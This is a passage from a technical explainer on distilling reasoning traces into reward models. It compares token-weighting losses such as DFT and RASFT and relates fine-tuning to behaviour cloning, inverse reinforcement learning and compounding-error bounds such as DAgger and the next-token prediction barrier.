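| Standard loss | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Focal loss (simplest form) | $1 - p$ | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| DFT | $p$ | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Threshold | 1 if $p \geq 0.2$, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |

DFT reduces the push on "plus" to a tenth, and the strongest push is now on "60", where the student's prediction was uncertain. Wu and colleagues tested DFT by training models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% on five tests before this training, 18.0% after standard training and 31.6% after DFT. On OlympiadBench, one of the five, standard training lowered the score from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%.

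The benefit depends on what the student already knows. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), by a group that overlaps with the RM-R1 team, compares the standard loss with the objective $-p$, which has the same gradient as DFT. The table gives one student for each of the paper's three main tasks.

| Task | Student | Typical probability of a target token before training | Standard loss | $-p$ |
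|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medical questions | LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Words drawn in keyboard characters | Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0.0% |

The gradient explains the last row. When a token has a probability of 0.01, the standard loss gives a push of 0.99, while $-p$ gives a push of about 0.01, from which the student hardly learns anything. In mathematics, by contrast, unlikely tokens seem to cause most of the harm. When Li, Qiu and colleagues kept the standard loss but ignored tokens with a probability below 0.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 38.2%, slightly more than with $-p$.

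DFT also loses the covering property. If the teacher writes the plus sign 60% of the time and "plus" 40%, the standard loss is lowest when the student copies these proportions, but the expected value of $-p$ is lowest when the student always writes the sign. This may help a student that needs only one good method, though it removes variety that later reinforcement learning could use.

A token's probability also can't show whether the student or the teacher is right. Suppose the student gives the wrong product, 112, a probability of 0.85 and the correct one, 102, only 0.1. These are the same probabilities as in the example of the plus sign and "plus", so DFT would mostly leave the mistake in place. Other rules use more of the student's prediction. EAFT gives more weight to tokens where the student's probabilities are spread out, according to the list of methods in *PriFT* (2026). *Which Tokens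 Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) proposes a weight based on the gap between the target's score and that of its strongest competitor. Neither rule would help with the wrong product, because the student's probabilities would look the same whether its confident prediction was right or wrong.

Li, He and colleagues reran four of these methods and got mixed results. In mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 20.0% with the standard loss, 34.7% with DFT and 19.8% with EAFT. In programming, it averaged 45.7% with the standard loss and 40.0% to 44.2% with the four alternatives. They point out that a weight of zero or more can weaken or strengthen a push but not reverse it. Their own method adjusts the learned changes after training and can reverse them. Its headline scores come from the best of 42 settings, chosen using the test results, so they probably overstate the gain.

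These experiments all trained models to solve problems or follow instructions, and none trained a reward model. For judgments in RM-R1's layout, either the standard loss or a rule like DFT could work better. The student probably gives the tags and headings low probability at first and has to learn them, which favours the standard loss. The prose between them can be worded in many equivalent ways, which favours a rule like DFT.

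### Weighting whole traces: RASFT

Token weights don't take into account whether the student could already solve the problem without the teacher. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, measure this directly and use the result to weight whole traces. For each selected problem, the procedure is as follows:

1. The student makes three attempts, and a program checks the answers. The share of correct attempts is $\zeta$.
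2. The teacher's trace and the student's correct attempts form a pool. The wrong attempts count towards $\zeta$ but play no other part in training.
3. The teacher's trace gets a weight that falls from 3 to 1 as $\zeta$ rises from 0 to 1, and each correct attempt gets a weight of 1. Dividing by the total turns the weights into shares.
4. The loss of each token is multiplied by its trace's share, by the token's own probability as in DFT, and by a ratio that shrinks as the student moves away from the original model.

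The ratio compares the original model's probability for the trace with the student's current one, averaged per token:

$$r = \left(\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

It falls as the trace becomes more likely than at the start, and the researchers keep it between 0.4 and 1.1. To save time, the student attempts only problems where its current loss is neither very low nor very high. For all other problems, training uses only the teacher's trace.

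The settings for the Qwen mathematics models lead to these shares:

| Correct attempts | Weight of the teacher's trace | Its share of the pool | Its share if all traces had equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 of 3 | 2.33 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 of 3 | 1.67 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The adaptive weights only matter for problems the student solves some of the time. When every attempt fails, the teacher's trace is the only one in the pool, so its share is 1 whatever its weight. This limits the sense in which the method gives stronger guidance on hard problems, as Miao and colleagues describe it.

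They trained each model on 10,000 problems and averaged the results over six mathematics tests or two programming tests:

| Student | Task | Standard loss | DFT | RASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 13.48% | 24.19% | 27.72% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 19.38% | 32.06% | 32.33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 1.46% | 2.57% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Programming | 52.13% | 59.62% | 60.78% |
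| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Programming | 58.71% | 63.89% | 65.31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Programming | 21.70% | 24.15% | 31.63% |

RASFT has the highest average in every row, but most of its lead over the standard loss seems to come from the token probability, a factor it shares with DFT. Without that factor, RASFT reached 14.38% on the first row, less than one point above standard training. Removing the student's attempts lowered the average to 25.05%, weighting all traces equally lowered it to 25.53%, and removing the ratio lowered it to 27.30%.

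The smaller differences are uncertain because the researchers used a single random seed. Changing the number of attempts per problem also affected the results more than some of the gains in the table. The 1.5B model's average rose to 29.33% with five attempts and fell to 26.37% with nine, while RASFT's lead over DFT for the 7B mathematics model is 0.27 points. RASFT also took about 2.4 times as many training hours as the standard loss.

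The method needs an automatic check, which Miao and colleagues acknowledge is hard to provide for open-ended tasks. In preference data, the label can serve as the check, but a random verdict passes it half the time. With three attempts per pair and the weights above, a student that guessed at random would give the teacher's trace an average share of 59%. The other 41% would go to the student's own judgments that were correct by chance, on the pairs where it most needs the teacher.

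## In what sense is this imitation learning?

No term in the negative log-likelihood depends on whether a verdict is right. The student learns to predict a written judgment, and the label matters only because the researchers made every verdict in the training set agree with it. This puts distillation close to imitation learning, which *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines as learning to match an expert's behaviour from demonstrations alone. The learner succeeds if it does about as well as the expert on some reward function, which it never observes. The expert can be any decision-maker, including a mediocre one. Early applications included driving and helicopter flight, where demonstrating a skill is easier than writing a formula for doing it well.

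### Matching the terms

Imitation learning theory divides a task into steps. At each step the learner is in a state and takes an action, and a transition rule determines the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. All of these terms have a counterpart in trace distillation:

| Imitation learning | Trace distillation | In the multiplication example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt, both responses and the tokens so far | The question, 102, 112 and "so 60" |
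| Action | The next token | "plus" |
| Transition | Appending the token | "so 60 plus" |
| Policy | The student's next-token probabilities | 0.10 for "plus", 0.85 for the plus sign |
| Expert | The teacher | Claude or o3 |
| Demonstration | A trace with its verdict | The worked sum, then A |
| Unobserved reward | Whether the verdict matches the label | 1 for A, 0 for B |

Behaviour cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. It treats each state in the demonstrations as an input and the expert's action as the correct output, then trains the policy by ordinary supervised learning. The most basic version counts the steps where the learner's choice differs from the expert's. On the phrase "so 60 plus 42", a student that always picked its top token would make one mistake in four. The more common version uses the logarithmic loss:

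$$-\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and the expert's action at step $h$, and $H$ is the number of steps. Replacing $s_h$ with the prompt and the preceding tokens, and $a_h$ with the next token, gives the negative log-likelihood exactly. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) uses the same sum to train a policy to imitate players of the computer game StarCraft II from recorded games, and notes that this is similar to training a language model.

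*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that imitating the expert's whole texts leads to the same loss as imitating its separate choices, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. Matching how often the expert reaches each state-action pair leads to a different loss, which weights each token by its position.

Because of this equivalence, results about behaviour cloning also apply to distillation, under the same conditions. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a bound on how far the student can fall short of the expert if training minimises the loss exactly. Training can't do this for neural networks in general, and the paper reports no known study of how the remaining error affects performance. RM-R1's distillation makes one pass over about 8,700 examples in batches of 128, or roughly 68 updates,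 so it probably stops well short of the minimum.

Chen and colleagues write in their ICLR 2026 slides that distillation "resembles" imitation learning, while Yu and colleagues call standard fine-tuning behaviour cloning. The loss is that of behaviour cloning, but "resembles" suits the rest of the RM-R1 procedure, which differs from textbook imitation learning in several ways.

### Where the likeness is weaker

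Imitation learning usually relies on demonstrations because no reward is available, but RM-R1 has one. Chen and colleagues define the task as maximising the probability that the verdict equals the label, and the reinforcement learning stage rewards the model when the two match. They distil first because a model that has never trained on reasoning traces may struggle to judge consistently. The demonstrations therefore prepare the model for reinforcement learning rather than replace a missing reward.

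The student can already read, calculate and write a judgment when prompted, so 8,700 demonstrations only have to change how it does these things. Standard theory doesn't describe this well. In the results of Foster and colleagues, the number of demonstrations required grows with the logarithm of the number of policies the learner might choose from. That count doesn't reflect how pretraining makes some policies much easier to reach than others. The main analysis also assumes that one of the available policies is the expert's, but a student with 7 billion parameters may be unable to match o3.

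Selecting the demonstrations is a smaller departure, since it is often done in imitation learning. The StarCraft researchers wanted their agent to copy strong players, but keeping only the best games left too little data and hurt generalisation. They therefore trained on all the games first, then on the top-tier games with a lower learning rate. In RM-R1, however, a second expert's demonstrations replaced those the first expert got wrong, so the student imitates a mixture of two experts, one of which had access to the label.

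The demonstrations from o3 may also leave out much of the reasoning behind them. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, o3 works through a problem in an internal chain of thought, which users can see only as a summary. The traces Chen and colleagues collected from o3 are therefore text written after the hidden reasoning. Someone cloning a driver needs only the steering, not the driver's thoughts, but in distillation the text is supposed to be the reasoning. If o3 calculated 17 × 6 in private and then wrote a neat explanation, the student would learn to write only the explanation, and would have to do any missing work in the visible text or inside the network.

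The last difference is that the student, here the reward model, is copying a judge. In imitation theory, the learner is normally tested on starting situations from the same source as the expert's. But a chat model trained with a reward model learns to exploit the reward model's errors, so the reward model has to score more and more of the cases it judges badly.

### The loss as a policy gradient

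Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward $J(\theta)$ of the texts the student writes itself. For a reward $r(x, y)$, the gradient of that expectation is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is called the policy gradient, and it raises the log-probability of each text in proportion to its reward. Wu and colleagues derived DFT, their rule for weighting tokens by probability, by writing the gradient of the standard loss in the same form. For a single demonstration $y^*$, the direction in which training moves the parameters is

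$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The indicator removes every text except $y^*$, and the two probabilities cancel, so the equation is exact. The right-hand side is a policy gradient in which the reward, 1 for an exact copy of the demonstration and 0 for any other text, is divided by the model's probability of producing that text.

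Under this reading, the target is narrow. In the multiplication example, a judgment that ends in A but has a plus sign where the teacher wrote "plus" receives no reward, while RM-R1's later reinforcement learning would give it +1.

It is less clear that the division explains why standard training often generalises poorly, as Wu and colleagues say it does. The four-token phrase from the earlier example has probability 0.036, so its weight is 28. For a trace of 200 tokens at 0.9 each, the weight is about 1.4 billion. Wu and colleagues write that such weights make the gradient excessively large, but the student would produce that trace only about seven times in ten billion attempts, so the two factors cancel. The push on a target token's score still can't exceed 1. *GFT* (2026) similarly describes standard fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward and high variance.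 That would be true if the trainer waited for the student to write the teacher's trace by chance, but the trainer takes the trace from the dataset. Wu and colleagues describe the reinforcement learning reading as solely "a theoretical lens".

The derivation doesn't fully justify DFT either. Cancelling the division would require multiplying the loss by the probability of the whole trace. For the 200-token trace, this would shrink the gradient by a factor of 1.4 billion, and the student would learn almost nothing. Wu and colleagues say whole-trace weights can be numerically unstable, so they weight each token by its own probability instead. This token version doesn't follow from the identity, so the support for it is experimental.

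*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same connection to propose a different correction. Policy-gradient methods often subtract a baseline, the student's usual reward, from the reward for each attempt, so that training responds to how much better than usual the attempt was. Standard fine-tuning in effect has a reward of 1 and a baseline of 0. The paper sets the baseline to the student's current success rate on the problem, so a problem the student solves three times in four gets a weight of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

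The paper criticises standard training for using the same coefficient for mastered and unsolved examples. The coefficient is the same, but the gradient approaches zero as the probability of the demonstrated text approaches 1. The baseline makes a difference when the student can solve the problem in its own words but still assigns the teacher's words a low probability. It would be less informative for judgments between two responses, because a student that guessed at random would get a weight of 0.5, as if it had mastered half the task.

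### Filtered traces and a bound on reward

If we interpret the loss as a policy gradient, only the demonstrated text earns a reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the loss to a more useful reward that depends on whether the output is correct. They show that behaviour cloning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the expected reward.

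Let $R(y)$ be 1 if a trace ends in the right verdict and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the writer produces the trace before filtering. The student's expected reward then satisfies

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, R(y)\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[R(y)\left(1 + \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

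*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves the bound for the case where only one text counts as correct, and the same two steps work here. The first step rewrites an average over the student's traces as a weighted average over the writer's, assuming that the writer could have produced anything the student might write. If it couldn't, the weighted average can only underestimate the true reward, so the bound still holds. The second step uses the inequality $u \geq 1 + \log u$, which holds for every positive $u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. On the right-hand side of the resulting bound, only the average of $R(y) \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ depends on the student. That average is the log-likelihood of the traces that pass the filter, so reducing the loss on them raises the bound.

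To illustrate the bound, suppose the writer solves 17 × 6 correctly as "60 + 42" half the time and as "120 − 18" a quarter of the time, and makes a mistake the remaining quarter of the time. We treat each of these three responses as a single text.

| Student | "60 + 42" | "120 − 18" | Mistake | Expected reward | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the writer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
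| Copies only the correct traces | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Strongly prefers one method | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Uses only one method | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −∞ |

The bound is highest for the student that copies only the correct traces, so in this example a perfect imitator of the filtered data is always right, which supports filtering. But the last student is also always right, even though its loss is infinite and its bound is minus infinity.

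The bound also gets much weaker for long traces. Suppose all the traces pass the filter and have 200 tokens, and the student gives every token 10% less probability than the writer did. The ratio $p_\theta/q$ is then about 7 in ten billion, and the bound is about −20. The expected reward can't be negative, so this bound adds no information, and raising it to −10 wouldn't guarantee any more correct verdicts. Training on long traces may well still raise the reward, but the inequality doesn't explain why.

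*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the bound loosens as the student moves away from the reference model. Qin and Springenberg tighten it by multiplying the loss by an importance weight, the ratio of the student's probability to the reference model's. They report 66.7% on AIME 2024 with this method, equivalent to 20 of the 30 problems. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* keeps the weights between 0.2 and 1.8 in its own tests of the method, following the original settings.

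The reward in the bound also shares the filter's limitation, because both check only the final verdict. Every trace in RM-R1's distillation set ends in the labelled verdict, so $R(y)$ is 1 for all of them, including any that reached it by a lucky guess. At best, the bound applies to verdicts on the training pairs, and not to new pairs or the quality of the reasons.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out another drawback of filtering. Without negative examples, the objective encourages the student to stay close to the source of the data, which limits its progress until someone collects new samples. RM-R1's distillation has no negative examples, so the student receives no penalty for wrong verdicts until the reinforcement learning stage.

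### Inferring a reward from the traces

Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations, but it infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. The policy can use different words from the expert's if they score well.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to reasoning traces with a method called R-AIRL. It trains two models together: a policy that writes traces and a critic that scores their tokens. The obvious way to train the critic would be to have it tell expert traces from the policy's, but it could do that by style alone. Fanconi and colleagues therefore put text from both sources in each class:

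- The positive examples are the expert traces, plus the policy's traces that reach the same answer as the expert.
- The negative examples are the policy's traces that reach a different answer, plus expert traces into which the researchers have inserted errors.

The critic estimates the probability $D$ that the trace is positive at each token it scores, and the reward is $\log D - \log(1 - D)$. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of 2.2, and 0.5 gives 0. The critic can score only the last token (sparse), every fifteenth token (interval) or every token (dense). Only the critic trains for the first 250 steps, and then training alternates between the critic and the policy. The policy generates several traces for each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

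The researchers tested three student models on GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU-Pro (broad academic questions) and MedReason (clinical questions). The table compares standard fine-tuning on the expert traces with the best of the three R-AIRL versions.

| Test | Student | Standard fine-tuning | Best R-AIRL | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | Sparse |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | Sparse |
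| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | Sparse |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 50.6% | Interval |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | Sparse |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | Sparse |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | Sparse |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | Sparse |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 69.2% | Dense |

R-AIRL wins in seven of the nine rows. The count would be the same if only the sparse version were used, so it doesn't depend on picking the best version for each row. However, only the three gains on GSM8K are clearly larger than the uncertainty. The other four are between 1.7 and 2.5 points, with overlapping confidence intervals.

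GSM8K is also the only one of the three tests with demonstrations written by people. Mendes and colleagues found that imitating human solutions directly can make a model worse, so part of the large gain on GSM8K may come from letting the student keep its own way of writing. RM-R1's demonstrations come from language models, so it is more like the other two tests, where the advantage is small.

The critic remains useful after training. Fanconi and colleagues had each policy write 16 traces per question and used the critic to choose one. The critic's choice beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from the dense Qwen2.5-7B policy on GSM8K. Training had gone badly for that policy, and using the critic raised its score from 38.4% to 55.7%, still far below the 85.8% that the sparse version reached without selection.

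In another test, the researchers inserted one error into each correct GSM8K trace in a set and checked whether the reward dropped most sharply near it. The best result was 86.1%, from the interval critic, but chance would give 56% because that critic scores blocks of 15 tokens. The dense critic for Llama3.1-8B beat chance by a wider margin, locating the error to within one token in 65.8% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. The critics had trained on traces with inserted errors, so natural mistakes may be harder for them to find.

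A critic like this could help a reasoning reward model because it scores the steps of a judgment, while RM-R1's reward covers only the verdict. But R-AIRL sorts the policy's traces by answer agreement, which is a weak test when only two verdicts are possible. Fanconi and colleagues tested R-AIRL on arithmetic, medicine and science. They list open-ended tasks among those they haven't covered, and such tasks make up a large part of what reward models judge.

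## Do small copying errors build up over a long trace?

Because of teacher forcing, the student always continues the teacher's text during distillation, whereas in use it continues its own. If it writes early on that 7 × 6 is 52, it must continue from an error that may not appear in any training trace. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and Yu and colleagues list it among the intrinsic limitations of behaviour cloning.

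The longer the trace, the more likely the student is to depart from the teacher somewhere in it. Suppose the student has a 0.1% chance at each token of departing from what the teacher would have written. The chance that it never departs in $n$ tokens is then $0.999^n$, which is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and 13.5% for 2,000. At 5,355 tokens, the average length of DeepSeek's training examples, it is 0.5%. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that some researchers have speculated that such errors fundamentally limit next-token prediction.

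However, many departures are harmless because they only swap one wording for another, such as "plus" for the plus sign. If a teacher writes the sign 60% of the time and "plus" 40% of the time, two of its attempts would differ at that token in 48% of cases. The student can also correct real mistakes. After writing that 7 × 6 is 52, it might check the total another way, as 120 − 18, and find 102. To take invented rates, if only one departure in 50 were a real error and the student corrected half of those, 98% of 2,000-token traces would contain no uncorrected error. The 13.5% therefore depends heavily on what counts as an error.

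The calculation also assumes that the chance of departure per token does not depend on the length of the trace. Most of the theory on this subject is about whether that is true.

### Errors that grow with the square of the length

The classical result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. A task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. If the learner makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, then

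$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learner's policy and $\pi^*$ the expert's. The argument is short when the expert always takes the same action in a given state. The chance of at least one mistake in $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$. After a mistake, the learner may be in a state it has never seen, where nothing limits its error rate, so the run could cost up to $T$ more than the expert's. Multiplying the two gives $T^2\epsilon$.

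Small errors do build up this badly in some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a 2006 sequence-prediction example whose formula fits a learner continuing an alternating string of zeros and ones. The learner looks at the previous digit and writes the opposite, with a 0.1% chance of a slip each time. One slip makes every later digit wrong until a second slip corrects the pattern. If the learner were given the correct previous digit each time, it would average 0.2 mistakes in 200 digits and 2 in 2,000. When it continues its own output, it averages about 18 in 200 and 755 in 2,000.

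A judge is in a better position than this learner because it isn't penalised for each token. A wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1 however long the trace is, so the same argument gives a bound of $T\epsilon$ instead of $T^2\epsilon$. This bound still grows with length. At 2,000 tokens with a 0.1% error rate it equals 2, which is uninformative because the penalty can't exceed 1.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

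Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains the learner on the states it actually reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains to copy it.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the researchers record the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action it would take in each of those states.
4. The researchers add these pairs to all the earlier data and train the learner again.
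5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the version that does best in validation.

In early rounds the expert can take over some of the steps, because a poor learner would otherwise spend its time in states that a better one never reaches. With enough rounds, the bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the best available policy on all the states the learners visited, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length $T$. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ if one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, and the cost can then grow with the square of the length again.

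For a trace, $u$ depends on what the teacher would do with the student's text. A teacher that read "7 × 6 is 52" and wrote "wait, that should be 42" would show the student how to recover, but one that went on to add 60 and 52 without comment would not. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods, and on handwriting recognition, where it was competitive with the best methods.

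RM-R1's correction step is a little like DAgger, since o3 receives a failed trace and writes a better one. But the failed traces come from Claude, so they contain Claude's mistakes rather than the student's. Giving o3 the student's own failed judgments would be closer to DAgger. Mendes and colleagues cite DAgger as an inspiration for building traces partly from the student's own proposed tokens. However, they write all the traces before training starts, so the data isn't updated as the student changes.

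### Why length can drop out of the bound

The classical bound starts from an error rate per step. Foster and colleagues start from the whole trace instead. They measure the gap between teacher and student with the squared Hellinger distance, which for two distributions $q$ and $p$ over texts is

$$D_H^2(p, q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{p(y)} - \sqrt{q(y)}\right)^2$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that have no text in common. For a single token where the teacher's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the student's are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.13.

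Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the learner could end up with, $|\Pi|$ their number, and $n$ the number of demonstrations. If the teacher's policy is in $\Pi$ and training finds the policy with the lowest log loss, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$D_H^2 \leq \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Minimising the log loss is maximum likelihood estimation over whole traces, so the standard guarantees for that method apply. The length of the trace doesn't appear in those guarantees.

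If the teacher always writes the same trace for a given prompt, the student's expected reward is at most $4R\,D_H^2$ below the teacher's, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The proof uses the probability that teacher and student differ anywhere in the trace. This probability is the same whether the text comes from the teacher or the student, so switching from one to the other adds nothing to the bound.

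The simple calculation is weak because it assumes a fixed error rate per token. Suppose there are enough demonstrations to limit the chance of any departure in a trace to 10%. If the traces have 200 tokens, the average rate is about 0.05% per token. If they have 2,000, the rate must be about 0.005%. The student can achieve this lower rate because each long trace gives it ten times as many tokens to learn from. A rate fixed at 0.1% would push the chance of a departure above 10% once the traces were long enough.

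If a judge's reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, then $R = 1$. Together, the two results imply that the gap in accuracy is at most $8\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. With a million possible policies, 8,700 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is 1.6 percentage points for traces of any length. If the judge were instead rewarded for each good token, $R$ would equal the trace's length, and the bound would grow in proportion to it.

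The million policies are only for illustration. Counting every setting of 7 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each would give $\log|\Pi|$ of about 78 billion, and the bound would be about 70 million. The theorem therefore helps explain the role of length, but it can't be used to work out how many traces a real student needs.

### What the result assumes

The model has to use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. With separate parameters for each position, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with the length of the trace, and so would the judge's bound.

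Training also has to reach the minimum loss, or come close to it. Foster and colleagues show that an average excess loss of $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ per trace adds an amount of order $R\,\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ to the gap. This amount is small if the excess for a whole trace is small, but an excess of only 0.001 nats per token comes to 2 nats over 2,000 tokens, enough to make the bound uninformative for a judge. Incomplete training can therefore make the bound depend on length again, and RM-R1's training may well be incomplete after roughly 68 updates.

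Language models usually sample their text, so they don't write the same trace every time. For such a teacher, the guarantee is weaker:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{R \log n \,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is expected reward, so the left-hand side is the student's shortfall. The quantity $\sigma^2$ measures how much the teacher's random choices affect its expected reward, and it can't exceed the variance of the total reward. The bound still doesn't grow with length when $R$ is fixed. But halving the first term takes four times as many traces, whereas halving the bound for a teacher without randomness takes twice as many.

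Filtering removes the slow first term. A judge that is right 75% of the time, as Claude was on RM-R1's pairs, has a reward variance of 0.19. After the correction step, every trace ends in the labelled verdict, so the variance is zero. But the student has to copy a teacher that is never wrong on the training pairs, partly because o3 had seen the answers. A student that doesn't see the label may be unable to represent such a teacher.

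Under these assumptions, Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve the dependence on length for every set of policies. They also construct cases where interaction helps for a different reason. In one two-step task, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the learner can repair a bad first action in the second step. Learning the pattern from recorded demonstrations can take arbitrarily many of them, while DAgger learns the repair after a few rounds. A judgment might have the same structure if it could begin in many ways and checking the conclusion were easier, though Foster and colleagues say that their construction is artificial.

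### The experiment with brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by varying the length of several tasks. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider, the learner's shortfall stayed roughly constant or shrank as the number of steps rose from 50 to 500. These tasks don't become more complicated when they last longer.

In the language task, the model receives the beginning of a string made of three kinds of bracket and has to complete it so that every bracket closes in the right order. The expert was a small, six-layer version of GPT-2 trained to write completions of a chosen length. The learner had the same architecture with new random weights, and it scored 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the shortfall in the learner's score grew with the length of the completion.

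That looks like errors accumulating, which the theorem rules out. Foster and colleagues attribute it to complexity instead: longer completions require a more complicated policy, so $\log|\Pi|$ has to grow. As evidence, they show that a measure of the size of the expert's weights also rises with length. In a driving task, both the rise in this measure and the drop in performance were slight. The explanation is reasonable, but no experiment lengthened the strings while holding their complexity constant. Reasoning traces probably resemble the bracket task more than the walking task, because problems that need longer traces tend to be harder.

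### When the student can't represent the teacher

All of this assumes that some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when none does. They ask how much worse the trained student is than the best student available:

$$D_H^2(\text{trained student}) \leq C \cdot D_H^2(\text{best student}) + \text{sampling error}$$

Ideally, $C$ would be a small constant. But for the log loss, it grows in proportion to the length of the text, and it can be infinite if a student assigns zero probability to something the teacher produces.

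Suppose that the teacher writes exactly one trace of 2,000 tokens for each prompt, and that there are only two possible students. Student A copies the teacher perfectly, except on one prompt in 10,000, where it gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 0.1. Student B gives each token a probability of 0.9998 on every prompt. A departs from the teacher on about one prompt in 10,000, and B on about one in three. Yet the average loss per trace is 0.46 nats for A and 0.40 for B, so minimising the loss selects B. On the prompts where A fails, its loss is 2.3 nats per token, so the total grows with the length of the trace, even though the probability of departing from the teacher can't exceed 1.

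Rohatgi and colleagues then prove that changing the loss can't fully solve the problem. For any method that adds up a separate loss for each token, there are cases where $C$ grows at least in proportion to the length, however much data is available. They call this the next-token prediction barrier. It also applies to some interactive methods, so letting the student write its own text doesn't necessarily avoid it. A method that compares the probabilities of whole traces keeps $C$ constant, but it requires searching for the best policy against the worst-case alternative, which is impractical for large models.

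The barrier is less alarming in practice, because the theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't predict how much worse a real student will do. The proof uses policies with separate parameters for each step, whereas a transformer reuses the same ones. In the proof, the best student's distance from the teacher is also only $2^{-H}$ for a text of $H$ tokens. At 2,000 tokens, that is too small to notice, even after multiplying by the length. The risk still matters for RM-R1, whose students have as few as 7 billion parameters and learn from much stronger models.

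### Letting the student write and the teacher score

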